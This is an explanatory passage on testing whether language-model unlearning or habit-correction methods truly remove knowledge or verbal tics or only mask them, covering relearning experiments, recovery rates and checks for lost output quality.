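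Unlearning researchers use this kind of test to check whether a method has removed knowledge or only hidden it. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned their altered Llama on excerpts from the first three Harry Potter books. After 8,000 sentences, its score for book references came close to the original model's. But the excerpts are full of the missing material, so the model may have relearned some of it.

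Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this. They used sets of largely independent facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, so that learning some of them wouldn't help a model guess the rest. After applying an unlearning method to the whole set, they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They also retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two:

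$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with all three methods tested. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the rate would be well above zero even if a method had worked perfectly. But guessing doesn't explain a rate as high as 88%, which suggests that the methods hid most of the facts and removed few.

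Retraining on text unrelated to the unlearned material can also bring it back. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that retraining on harmless data restored the harmful capabilities that two unlearning methods had targeted. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler. On one benchmark about Harry Potter, it restored about as much of the unlearned material as text about wizards or Harry himself.

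Yoon and colleagues also found that sentence form matters more than subject in restoring what a model has unlearned. They had a model forget the full names of some invented authors. Fine-tuning it on questions about the full names of different authors restored the missing names after a few steps. Under one unlearning method, fine-tuning it on other facts about the original authors restored nothing even after many steps, although those sentences contained the authors' names. Paraphrasing the material into many sentence forms before unlearning it made the forgetting more durable. A developer correcting the stock contrast might also train on many forms of it instead of one template.

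Continuing the invented example, suppose the developer tries a broader method that reduces all forms of the contrast from 60 to 15 per 10,000 words. She then fine-tunes both the original and the corrected model on old cookery articles, which contain 5 per 10,000 words. The original falls to 50, but the corrected model rises to 40. The articles can't explain that rise, because they would have pulled both models towards 5. The corrected model's rate has gone from 25% to 80% of the original's, so the old habit evidently survived the correction.

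How she runs the fine-tuning can change the result. Yoon and colleagues showed that an earlier benchmark had favoured some datasets by training on them for more steps. They gave every dataset the same number of steps, measured recovery after each step and reported the highest value. If the count is noisy, the highest of many measurements will be too high, so she should fine-tune and measure the original model in the same way.

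She should also try further training on more than one kind of text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods that lower the probability of unwanted text generally resist retraining on related material better, while methods that disrupt a model's internal representations better resist fine-tuning on unrelated material. A correction that survives training on the cookery articles might therefore fail after training on speeches.

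### How a habit differs from a fact

Unlearning tests count any recovery of the knowledge as a failure, even when it takes a jailbreak. That standard makes sense for weapon-building instructions. The requested-phrase test deliberately reverses it, because the developer wants the model to write "voice barely above a whisper" when asked, but only then.

The split between training and test facts doesn't work for verbal habits either. A model can't infer one person's birthday from another's, but every "not X, but Y" in the fine-tuning text trains it to write more of them. Retraining on some contrasts and testing for others would therefore measure new learning along with recovery. The finding about sentence form makes this worse, because the stock contrast is itself a sentence form. So the developer has to use text with few contrasts of any kind, which may make a surviving disposition harder to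 bring back.

Habits may also be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger ran their test on random birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. They suspect changes made by fine-tuning are relatively superficial and easy to reverse. Many verbal habits appear or grow during tuning, so they may behave more like the birthdays. But this was a single dataset, and the third method still had a high recovery rate.

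### Why a return doesn't identify the cause

If the habit returns after fine-tuning on text that contains little of it, the correction probably masked the tendency without removing it. DPO seems to have done this with toxic language in GPT2-medium, where small changes in earlier layers kept the neurons that promote it inactive. Unrelated training could disturb those changes and reactivate the neurons.

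But the result doesn't show how the model acquired the disposition. Suppose one model learned the stock contrast from a reward and another learned it from SFT examples. If a developer masked the habit in both with the same kind of training, it could return at the same speed in both. To identify the cause, she would still have to retrain without the suspected reward or data.

If a habit doesn't return after a single gentle fine-tuning run, that is only weak evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger had to search for good training settings, so they tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the most successful. Even a method designed to resist fine-tuning failed after a more extensive search. Deeb and Roger also warn that their test could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of the model.

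### Quality, diversity and meaning

A correction can pass every test described so far and still make the model worse. The developer should therefore check the meaning, accuracy and appropriateness of the model's output as well as how often the habit appears, as Boggia recommends.

Standard benchmarks can reveal some of the damage. Paech and colleagues tested their retrained versions of gemma-3-12b on the GSM8K maths problems. The original model scored 88.8%, the versions trained with FTPO scored between 87.6% and 88.9%, and those trained with DPO scored between 84.7% and 86.4%. The researchers also combined several measures of how many different words and phrases a text contains, controlling for length because longer texts repeat more words.

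A diversity score can miss a loss of quality. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* checked character names against civil registers and found that banning a fixed list of names more than halved the share that appeared in the registers. A story full of unusual invented names may score well for variety and still read badly.

Damage is most likely in material close to what the developer removed. The Llama model trained to forget Harry Potter seemed to keep its general abilities, but when Lynch and colleagues tested it on five related subjects, its score had fallen in four, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* adds that multiple-choice tests can't fully capture such over-forgetting, and recommends questions the model answers in its own words.

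Useful contrasts are the material most similar to the stock contrast. To test these, the developer can write prompts in which the user holds a mistaken belief, such as blaming the processor for a disk fault. People who don't know which model wrote each answer can then judge whether it corrects the mistake.
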